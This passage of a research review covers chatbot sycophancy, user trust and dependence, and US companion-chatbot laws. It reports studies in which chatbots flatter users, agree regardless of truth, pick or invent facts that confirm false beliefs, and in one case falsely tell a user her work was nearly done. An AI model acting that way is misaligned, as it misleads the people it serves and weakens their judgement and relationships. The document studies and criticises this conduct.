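| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 18 |
| "I don't know" | 29 | 12 |
| Apparent success if she notices a fifth of wrong answers | 71% | 84% |

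When the guessing assistant gives an answer, it is wrong one time in five, compared with about one in 70 for the cautious assistant. Yet a user who counts each "I don't know" as a failure will conclude from experience that the guessing assistant is clearly better. A company that relied on its users' ratings could draw the same conclusion and train its model to guess more. The test questions are harder than most of what people ask, so the difference between the assistants is probably smaller in everyday use.

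When the bookkeeper does have doubts, the easiest thing to do is ask the same chatbot again. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave 77 people a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, all using a chatbot with planted errors in its answers, and recorded every click and keystroke. The people who let the most errors into their finished work often hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the answer anyway. They also copied and pasted more and edited less. The study's time limits made the tasks hard to finish without the chatbot, so some of this may have been due to hurry.

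### Do people ask whether to trust an AI at all?

Beacock and colleagues disagree with an assumption behind everything above, that people who learn how unreliable an AI is will rely on it less. They think it reflects a misunderstanding of why people use AI. In 2025 they used video diaries and two-hour interviews at home or at work to study 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used ChatGPT. Participants kept using chatbots because they felt more capable with them. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, handling emotions and other people better, and in a few cases finding their way through institutions such as support services for an autistic child.

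Errors counted for little with some users. An American business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it kept telling her that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult and reach far more of her potential. A medical student who received investment advice based on an invented figure shrugged off the error, saying his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

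On this account, people ask whether the product leaves them better off, errors included, and trust has little to do with it. That can be sensible. Suppose the chatbot saves the bookkeeper ten minutes on each expense, and each mistake takes an hour to fix. Over 100 expenses she saves 1,000 minutes. If ten of them contain mistakes, she spends 600 minutes fixing them and still saves 400. She should stop using the chatbot only if it gets more than one expense in six wrong.

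The theory explains why people who know that a chatbot makes mistakes keep using it, which the older view can't. It also fits the logistics professionals who grew to trust a system they knew was flawed. But hidden errors are still a problem, because the bookkeeper needs to know the error rate to work out whether she is saving time. If half of 100 expenses are wrong and she notices a fifth of the mistakes, she sees ten and thinks she is 400 minutes ahead. All 50 mistakes take up 3,000 minutes, so she is actually 2,000 minutes behind.

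Users can also misjudge how much they gain from AI. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains people described may be illusory, or may consist of greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. One study that de Jong cites found that people performed better with a language model but became overconfident in their accuracy. Feeling more capable is therefore poor evidence of real improvement, and flattery can produce the same feeling.

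The study's design also favours its conclusion. The researchers recruited people who used a chatbot every day, so they didn't interview anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the work and employs several of the authors, and the finding that errors needn't drive customers away suits its business. The sample was small, and interviews record people's own explanations for what they do.

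Jones found that feedback about errors made people rely on the AI much less, which seems to contradict the agency account. But Jones recorded whether people accepted a particular answer, while Beacock asked whether they kept using the product. Someone could use a chatbot more and still accept fewer of its answers, because they check the ones that matter. Jones's participants also had little to gain from the AI except a correct answer, so they could judge it only on accuracy. A better test would give people an assistant that saves them substantial time and vary whether they learn of its mistakes.

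The interviews suggest people also differ in how they react to a failure. Those confident in their own judgement tended to blame the chatbot and move on. One salesman switched to a rival chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. People with less confidence were more likely to defer to the chatbot and blame themselves. One woman berated herself for the time she wasted having ChatGPT revise her emails, but still believed that whatever it wrote was better than her own work. Users like her may see many errors but blame the AI for few of them.

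Weighing gains against errors works best when the same person bears both. The salesman said he would accept a small chance of a wrong answer if he thought it would affect him little. But when the bookkeeper relies on a chatbot and misclassifies a client's van, she saves ten minutes and the client pays the penalty. She may never hear about the mistake, and even a client who complains will blame her, not the chatbot.

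## How agreement and warmth change whom people trust

When people can't check whether a chatbot's answer was right, they have to judge it by the conversation. The bookkeeper can see whether the chatbot agrees with her and how kindly it speaks. Both can affect how much she trusts it and how she thinks it compares with the people she used to ask.

### How agreement passes for evidence

Suppose she is 60% sure that her sister was in the wrong. A sensible friend who hears the story might agree 80% of the time if she is right and 40% of the time if she is mistaken. The friend's agreement is then twice as likely if she is right, so it should double her odds:

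$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{she is right})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{she is wrong})}$$

Her odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to one. One friend's agreement raises them to three to one, or 75%. If a second friend independently agrees, the odds rise to six to one, or 86%.

Now suppose she consults a chatbot that agrees with everyone. Both probabilities are 100%, so the fraction equals one and she should stay 60% sure however often it agrees. If she counts each reply as she would count a friend's, she reaches 86% after two agreements and 98% after five. She does the arithmetic correctly but is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies. She won't discover this from one conversation, because an honest adviser who happened to agree would sound much the same.

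Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give this problem a general form. An unbiased assistant draws its examples $d$ from the world, so $d \sim p(d \mid \text{truth})$. A sycophantic one draws them from the user's own hypothesis $h^*$, so $d \sim p(d \mid h^*)$. The user revises her beliefs by the same rule either way:

$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

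A user's beliefs converge on the truth with the unbiased assistant, but with the sycophantic one they converge on whatever she happened to suggest. Users of the sycophantic assistant each grow more certain, yet Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users stays exactly where it began.

They tested this with a number game. Each of 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence. A chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

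| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It could mislead them with sequences that obeyed the real rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "even numbers rising by two". Of the 720 sequences of three different even numbers up to 20, only eight rise in steps of two. A participant who thought the chatbot was choosing at random from the sequences in that range that fit the rule should therefore treat 8-10-12 as 90-to-one evidence for her guess over the true rule.

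The game took about five minutes, and little depended on it. The ordinary chatbot may also have reasonably read a guess as a request for an example that fitted it. The gap in confidence is less certain than it looks, because 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, though the contrast with random sequences is much more certain.

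*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether knowing about sycophancy protects people, using simulated users who reason perfectly. Each user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user gives an opinion and the chatbot replies with one of two relevant facts. When it is being sycophantic, it picks or invents the fact that best supports what the user just said. The researchers counted how many users became 99% sure of the false claim.

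Almost no users did so with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but didn't eliminate the problem, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were at much lower risk, but their risk was still elevated when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies. Above that level, they noticed the pattern and stopped believing it, so moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to them than heavy sycophancy.

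The simulation depends on settings that the researchers chose for plausibility, so its exact rates mean little. Chandra and his co-authors find some support in the transcripts of two real men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but carried on. Warnings may also fail to reduce a chatbot's influence, judging by the title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

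### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the best-known experiments on people's own judgement. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had said yes. They endorsed 47% of a third set of actions, which involved deception, illegality or other harm.

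The headline figure, that AI affirms people 49% more often than humans do, is probably a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47). The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

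| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated author (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
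| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but sycophantic replies still increased their sense of being in the right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

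In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more and were more willing to return, but the reply swayed their judgement no more than when they thought an AI had written it. Agreement evidently affects people even when they distrust its source. This experiment is new in the *Science* version. The earlier draft (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described only the other two, with 1,604 people.

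These are large effects for a single conversation, but the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved. There was no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap came from agreement and how much from criticism. It is also unknown who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

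### Three weeks with an agreeable confidant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, addressed the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot. To make it, they ran GPT-4o, which tends to validate people by default, and used a second pass to remove the validating language from its replies. They instructed the sycophantic version to agree with and support the user. Their five studies involved 3,075 people. Cheng and Lee were on the team, so this is not a fully independent check on the *Science* results.

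The first study asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance about their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI, but had no clear preference about where to get practical information. In the second study, 391 people talked to one of the two chatbots. Those with the sycophantic one felt that it gave more certainty, and more of the understanding and reassurance that people in the first study had preferred to get from someone close to them, but no more information.

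In the third study, 592 people talked to a chatbot and then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. If the bookkeeper feels that way after an evening with the chatbot, she may not call the friend who would have asked about her sister's side.

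The fourth study ran for three weeks with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. The conversations covered topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. Participants still preferred to turn to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take problems to it as to the people closest to them.

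They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic chatbot didn't make its users withdraw over the three weeks, but they seemed to enjoy other people's company less.

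The sycophantic group felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group, so greater certainty doesn't explain their shift towards asking the AI. They did feel more understood, which statistically accounted for 59% of the shift. Finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48% and feeling good afterwards for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the three feelings overlap.

Feeling understood also seems to explain the drop in social satisfaction, through a comparison between the AI and other people. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, but with the sycophantic chatbot this gap shrank to 0.13 points. Satisfaction fell where the gap shrank, and the researchers suggest that easy understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The chatbots had no memory between sessions,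 so these effects did not require it.

This explanation is less certain than the main results. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but could not assign them to feel understood, so the cause may be something else that accompanies that feeling. It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the satisfaction questions came during the trial and the people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people feel less understood by others, reduce their humility about their opinions or lower their overall mood.

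In the final study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled chatbots and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

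### Warmth without agreement

A friendly tone and agreement often occur together, so their effects are easy to confuse. Cheng's first experiment separated them by writing each reply in both a warm, human style and a flat, mechanical one. The style made no detectable difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

In another experiment, warmth made an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to one of four assistants, which all argued against it with the same arguments. One assistant praised the user's questions and added emojis, one used analogies from the user's job or hobbies, one did both, and one did neither. Each feature on its own reduced persuasion, and the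 plain assistant was the most persuasive. With all four assistants, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Praise can also make people trust an agreeable chatbot less. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept a balanced one, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. Adopting the user's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral, but when the chatbot was complimentary, it made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. A company that removed only the compliments from a sycophantic model might therefore make users trust it more.

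An older experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), tested how far users tolerate obvious agreement by giving 100 people factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. With standard ChatGPT, 94% used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% for a version built to agree with everything they said. Sixteen of the people who followed the agreeable version throughout never saw the correct answers, but 15 of those 16 still said it was unreliable. The exact percentages deserve little weight because Carro rejected 41% of submissions and made the sycophancy deliberately crude.

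Warmth can still do harm. In Kirk's month-long trial, warmer versions of a model increased attachment, and people may bring their problems to something they are fond of even if its tone doesn't make a particular claim more believable. Warmth can also bring more agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to express empathy, validate feelings and write as if to a close friend, and the models became less reliable and more sycophantic. Their instructions for rewriting replies were to keep all the facts the same, so a developer could cause this problem while trying to change only the tone.

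### When biased advice brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether talking to a chatbot moves people on opposite sides of a question further apart, as it should if agreement simply pushes people further in the direction they already lean. The study covered 30 decisions, including how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions. They said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then chose. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 249 experts to predict them, and 82% expected people to move apart.

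An ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people leaning in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The chatbot cut that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's side. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though many of the individual results were too uncertain to be conclusive on their own. On questions with a right answer, people also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

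Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and so discount its support. Suppose the bookkeeper is 60% sure she is right, and knows that her chatbot agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of those who are wrong. Its agreement multiplies her odds by only 90/80, which raises her confidence to 63%. Disagreement is rarer but more informative, since it multiplies her odds by 10/20 and lowers her confidence to 43%. She can learn from a biased adviser as long as she knows how biased it is, and the remaining 38% of considerations may include some she hadn't thought of.

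The evidence is indirect but consistent with discounting. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chance to learn how it tends to respond, converged more than occasional users did. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic than people were used to, the supporting share rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared, so the advice lost most of its benefit. Even then, opposite-leaning users did not end up further apart than people who had no chatbot.

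Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, since someone who was right to give generously may have given less after the conversation. The chats also lasted four minutes at most, and few of the decisions involved people's sense of identity. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage in politics or personal conflict.

### Why the results differ

The teams' findings disagree partly because they made different comparisons. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps explain this because it compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that were more and less agreeable. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. The "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, scored 0.64 points lower than the ordinary chatbot for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point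 scales. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

This supports Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that approval levels off at about the amount of agreement current chatbots provide. The other experiments fit that pattern.

| Study | What the researchers compared with the more agreeable chatbot | Users' response to the more agreeable one |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that disapproved | More trust, more willing to return |
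| Ibrahim and colleagues | One without validating language | Felt better understood |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |

The choice of comparison also affects the findings about judgement. In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim's team found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict, compared with a neutral chatbot. This suggests some of the large effects reported in *Science* came from the critical replies, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

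The subject of the conversation probably matters too. An investment has returns that a chatbot can explain, and a tax bill has a correct total, so even slanted advice about them brings in facts the user didn't supply. The bookkeeper's chatbot has only her account of the quarrel with her sister, so when it agrees with her, it mostly repeats what she told it. It is also harder for her to discount that agreement, because she never sees a correct answer that would show her how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

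The stakes are harder to assess. Conlon and Schwardmann paid people according to many of their decisions, which gave them a reason to take an opposing argument seriously. A real quarrel matters more than a few dollars, but admitting fault hurts, and that may make agreement more welcome. The studies also differ in length. An effect like the one on social satisfaction would be hard to detect in a four-minute chat about a budget, and the three-week trial did not test whether people made worse decisions. Researchers could find out which explanation matters most by giving the same people both kinds of problem, with disapproving, neutral, ordinary and sycophantic chatbots, and following them for several months.

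### What companies gain from agreement

If users' liking for agreement leads them to give higher ratings or return more often, a company has a reason to keep its assistant agreeable. Researchers have found that people rate agreeable assistants higher and, within a single session, choose them over less agreeable ones.

These studies have not shown that agreement makes people come back. Cheng's participants only said they would. Ibrahim's participants returned 12 times, but they earned a bonus for completing every session. Naveed and Fain found no difference in how many messages people exchanged with the four versions. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot again and honoured the answer for a few of them, which makes this a better measure than a stated intention. Extra sycophancy did not make people more likely to want the same chatbot. The best public evidence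 about real return visits is still the A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but that update changed several things at once.

If approval does level off, companies have little reason to make their models more sycophantic than they are now, which fits the absence of an upward trend since 2024. But they also have a reason not to make them much less sycophantic, because users liked Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot less than the ordinary one. This was despite its greater accuracy when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, where it finished with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot. In a second study, where 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's feedback, the objective version did not detectably improve the finished writing. A clear improvement might have changed their minds.

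Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately, so users may have rated the objective version lower more for how it disagreed than for the disagreement itself. If so, a company could keep the accuracy and recover some of the approval by training its model to disagree more gracefully. It could test this by giving some users such a model for several months and counting how many stay.

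## What product changes, lawsuits and laws can do

People who want to limit dependence on AI and misplaced trust in it can try to change a company's incentives to seek more use, how it trains and releases models, the features it builds, or its users' judgement. Changing the incentives would do the most, because a company that gained nothing from dependence would have no reason to undo the other changes. Companies are unlikely to change these incentives on their own.

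Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documentation of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. Developers had addressed discrimination and hate speech from the start but wrote much less about addiction and lost skill. The researchers think one reason is that companies focus on what the law requires, though they admit this explanation rests heavily on their own perception. If this explanation is right, laws and lawsuits could make companies take dependence seriously by attaching a financial cost to it.

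### Training and release decisions

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

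The promise addresses what went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI gave favourable figures more weight than the doubts of expert testers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept it, because a blocked release normally leaves no public trace. The "Code Orange" message of October 2025 offers mixed, indirect evidence. It suggests that OpenAI had accepted some loss of appeal for a safer version, but also that it was pressing staff to raise daily use. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if its testers objected to a version that users loved. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing sycophancy scores for the versions it releases and the ones it rejects.

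Companies could also train models on long-term outcomes instead of immediate reactions. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better long-term measures, but gave no results.

Such measures are slow to collect. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives by about a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, a company would need roughly 400 people on each version of its product. To detect a rise in problematic use from 6% to 7%, it would need about 9,500 on each. A company with a billion users can find that many people, but it still has to wait to see how they change. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so results from a six-month study would have arrived at least two updates late.

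Using the result for training is harder still. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, but if the bookkeeper has 300 exchanges in a month and then answers a survey, the developer has only one answer for judging 300 replies. A quarrel, a cold or a tax deadline that month could also affect her answer. People who gave up on the product may not answer at all.

What a company measures matters as much as how long it waits to measure it. Thirty-day retention is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but it counts a user as a success even if she keeps coming back because she can no longer write her own reports. The company would learn more by asking her to spend an afternoon without the product and checking whether she can still write one.

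### Reminders, questions and slower delegation

Users can dismiss a break reminder with one click, and OpenAI published no test results when it introduced its reminders. The intervals lawmakers have chosen also limit what reminders can do. California's 2025 law and Oregon's 2026 law both set the interval for minors at three hours, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Adults in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged four to six minutes of use a day. A three-hour reminder might reach someone in the middle of a crisis, but it would never appear for a person who confides in a chatbot for 20 minutes every evening.

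Another approach is for the assistant to ask questions before it answers. OpenAI says that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them weigh the decision but leave it to them. This approach makes sense for the bookkeeper's quarrel, because the chatbot knows only her side. Asking what her sister would say could bring in facts that wouldn't come up if the chatbot just agreed with her.

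The direct test of this idea involved only four software engineering students. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks students reflective questions about their own written answers and refuses to give advice. The four students tried it for about 15 minutes, three with the questions and one without. The three rated their experience at 1.50 on average, and the fourth rated it at 0.

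A control group of one person is too small to be usable, and a rating of user experience doesn't show whether users' trust matched the AI's reliability. Hassan and colleagues count one student's description of "talking with someone real" as a sign of appropriate trust, but it could just as well be a sign of inappropriate trust.

A chatbot that only asks questions would be useless for finding a tax category, so the method suits personal decisions better than factual questions. It also makes conversations longer, and a company couldn't tell from message counts alone whether its chatbot was helping people think or just keeping them talking.

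Proposals for addressing skill loss come mostly from theory. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a model to compare ways of keeping people on the side of the dividing curve where they stay skilled. In the earlier example, a bookkeeper with a skill of 0.4 delegated 30% of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5 and ended up with no skill.

One remedy is to add a cost, $\lambda$, to every delegated task, so that she delegates more only when

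$$(1-\theta)^2 > (1-\theta_a)^2 + \lambda$$

where $\theta$ is her skill and $\theta_a$ is the AI's. The cost could be a product that asks for her own attempt before it drafts anything, or an employer that rewards practice. With $\lambda$ at 0.11, she treats the AI's error of 0.25 as if it were 0.36, the same as her own. She then has no reason to delegate more, practice raises her skill, and she ends up fully skilled. The price is worse work in the meantime, because for a while the AI really would have done those tasks better.

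A teacher could instead penalise AI-generated work. In the model, a detected piece counts as an error of 0.5 instead of 0.25. To match the effect of the cost above, the teacher would need to detect 44% of such work. The model leaves out false accusations, which would punish students who practised. An employer who wants staff to use AI would not want this remedy.

Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who cut back faster whenever their own work beats the AI's. This enlarges the safe region, but it wouldn't help the bookkeeper, because her work never beats the AI's. It would help an expert who has started delegating too much.

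She would do better if her delegation grew more slowly. If she adjusts how much she delegates at a sixth of the default speed, her skill in the model passes the AI's before she delegates enough to become trapped. A firm could slow delegation by letting new staff hand over more of their work in stages. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that enough practice leads to perfect skill. Huang and Vishnoi call the model stylised and have not fitted it to data from real people.

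### Showing users past errors

There is better evidence for outcome checks. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people could tell an accurate assistant from an inaccurate one only if they learned the right answers. A product could give similar feedback by picking ten of its past answers at random each month and asking the user to check them.

Ten checks are enough to reveal a chatbot that is wrong half the time. But if only one answer in 20 is wrong, there is a 60% chance that all ten will pass. The bookkeeper would have to check 59 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, which would take about five hours at five minutes each. Random checks are therefore a slow way to find a good assistant's rare mistakes. They could even make matters worse, since people in the experiments were more likely to accept an error from an assistant that had been reliably accurate.

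A less expensive option is to use corrections that already exist. When the tax office rejects a category, accounting software could trace the entry back to the chatbot conversation that produced it and show the user both the rejection and the conversation. The chatbot's maker has little commercial reason to build this, because people who see a chatbot's errors rely on it less.

### The warning-label experiment

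Lawmakers often prefer a label to a change in the product, since a label leaves users free to decide. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment with 2,610 people who had each been through a dispute similar to one of four the researchers described. Each person discussed a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat throughout.

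The table gives the difference from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Warning that it may agree with you when you are wrong | Same warning, plus harm to relationships and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeming objective | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
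| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The two explicit warnings made people think a little less of the chatbot, but did not detectably change how they judged their own behaviour or whether they meant to make amends. The notice that the chatbot was an AI changed nothing that the researchers measured.

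Warning labels may fail to counter an AI's flattery because they appeal to deliberate judgement, whereas flattery may work through feelings. None of the labels tested made people feel less understood or cared for. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Or a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which in other research has made people rely on AI more.

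The experiment doesn't prove that labels have no effect on judgement. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. The results rule out an increase that large in willingness to repair from the longest label, but that label could still have reduced people's feeling of being in the right by up to 0.20 standard deviations. Even that would be a small effect. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the reduction would be 0.3 points, whereas sycophantic replies in Cheng's live chats raised the feeling by a full point compared with critical ones.

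The study also had everyone talk to the sycophantic chatbot, with no neutral one for comparison, so nobody can tell how much influence there was for a label to remove. Ibrahim's earlier comparison with a neutral chatbot suggests there may have been little. Even so, the result weakens the case for labels as a main defence. Labels make people less inclined to return, which gives companies a reason to resist them, and the drop in trust could persuade a regulator that users are now protected.

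### What US states require

In the first seven months of 2026, American governors signed 16 of about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. California and New York have since enacted stronger laws.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 laws on companion chatbots, including two from 2025. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer people who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. The AI notice is essentially the same as the banner that had no detectable effect in the experiment. It may still stop someone from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but it does not remedy flattery.

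Ten of the 12 go further for minors, generally requiring reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against features that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards. The table shows the provisions most closely related to engagement and emotional dependence, including those of the two later laws.

| State law | Main restrictions for users under 18 | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | Emotional appeals to chat longer or more often; simulated distress at leaving or deleting an account; using the relationship to ask for money; promoting isolation or dependence | January 2027 |
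| Oregon, SB 1546 | Simulated distress when the user wants to stop; simulated emotional dependence; break reminders every three hours | January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Offering a companion that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions | 2027 |
| New York, S9051B | Flattery; claims to have emotions or a relationship with the child; encouraging secrecy | January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Limits on time, memory and notifications; excessive praise; encouraging emotional reliance | Main duties in July 2027 |

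Washington's list, set out in Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, closely resembles the replies tested in the goodbye experiments. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes Oregon's similar ban on a reply that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to leave. But the most effective reply in those experiments hinted at something more to say and expressed no distress, so Oregon's rule may not cover it. Washington's list is open-ended, so a court could decide that it includes such hints.

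California's law has the most detailed limits. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings for a minor, which only a parent can change, must limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, turn off notifications, and stop the chatbot from carrying earlier conversations into new ones. Companies must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

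Several provisions of California's law affect companies' incentives and release decisions. A company can't use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertising, except for interest in a product expressed during the current session. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, it must assess the risks to children and act on them. Independent auditors will check whether it complies. OpenAI voluntarily promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, while California legally requires companies to deal with some of these problems before release.

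*A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and that families can sue over some violations. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

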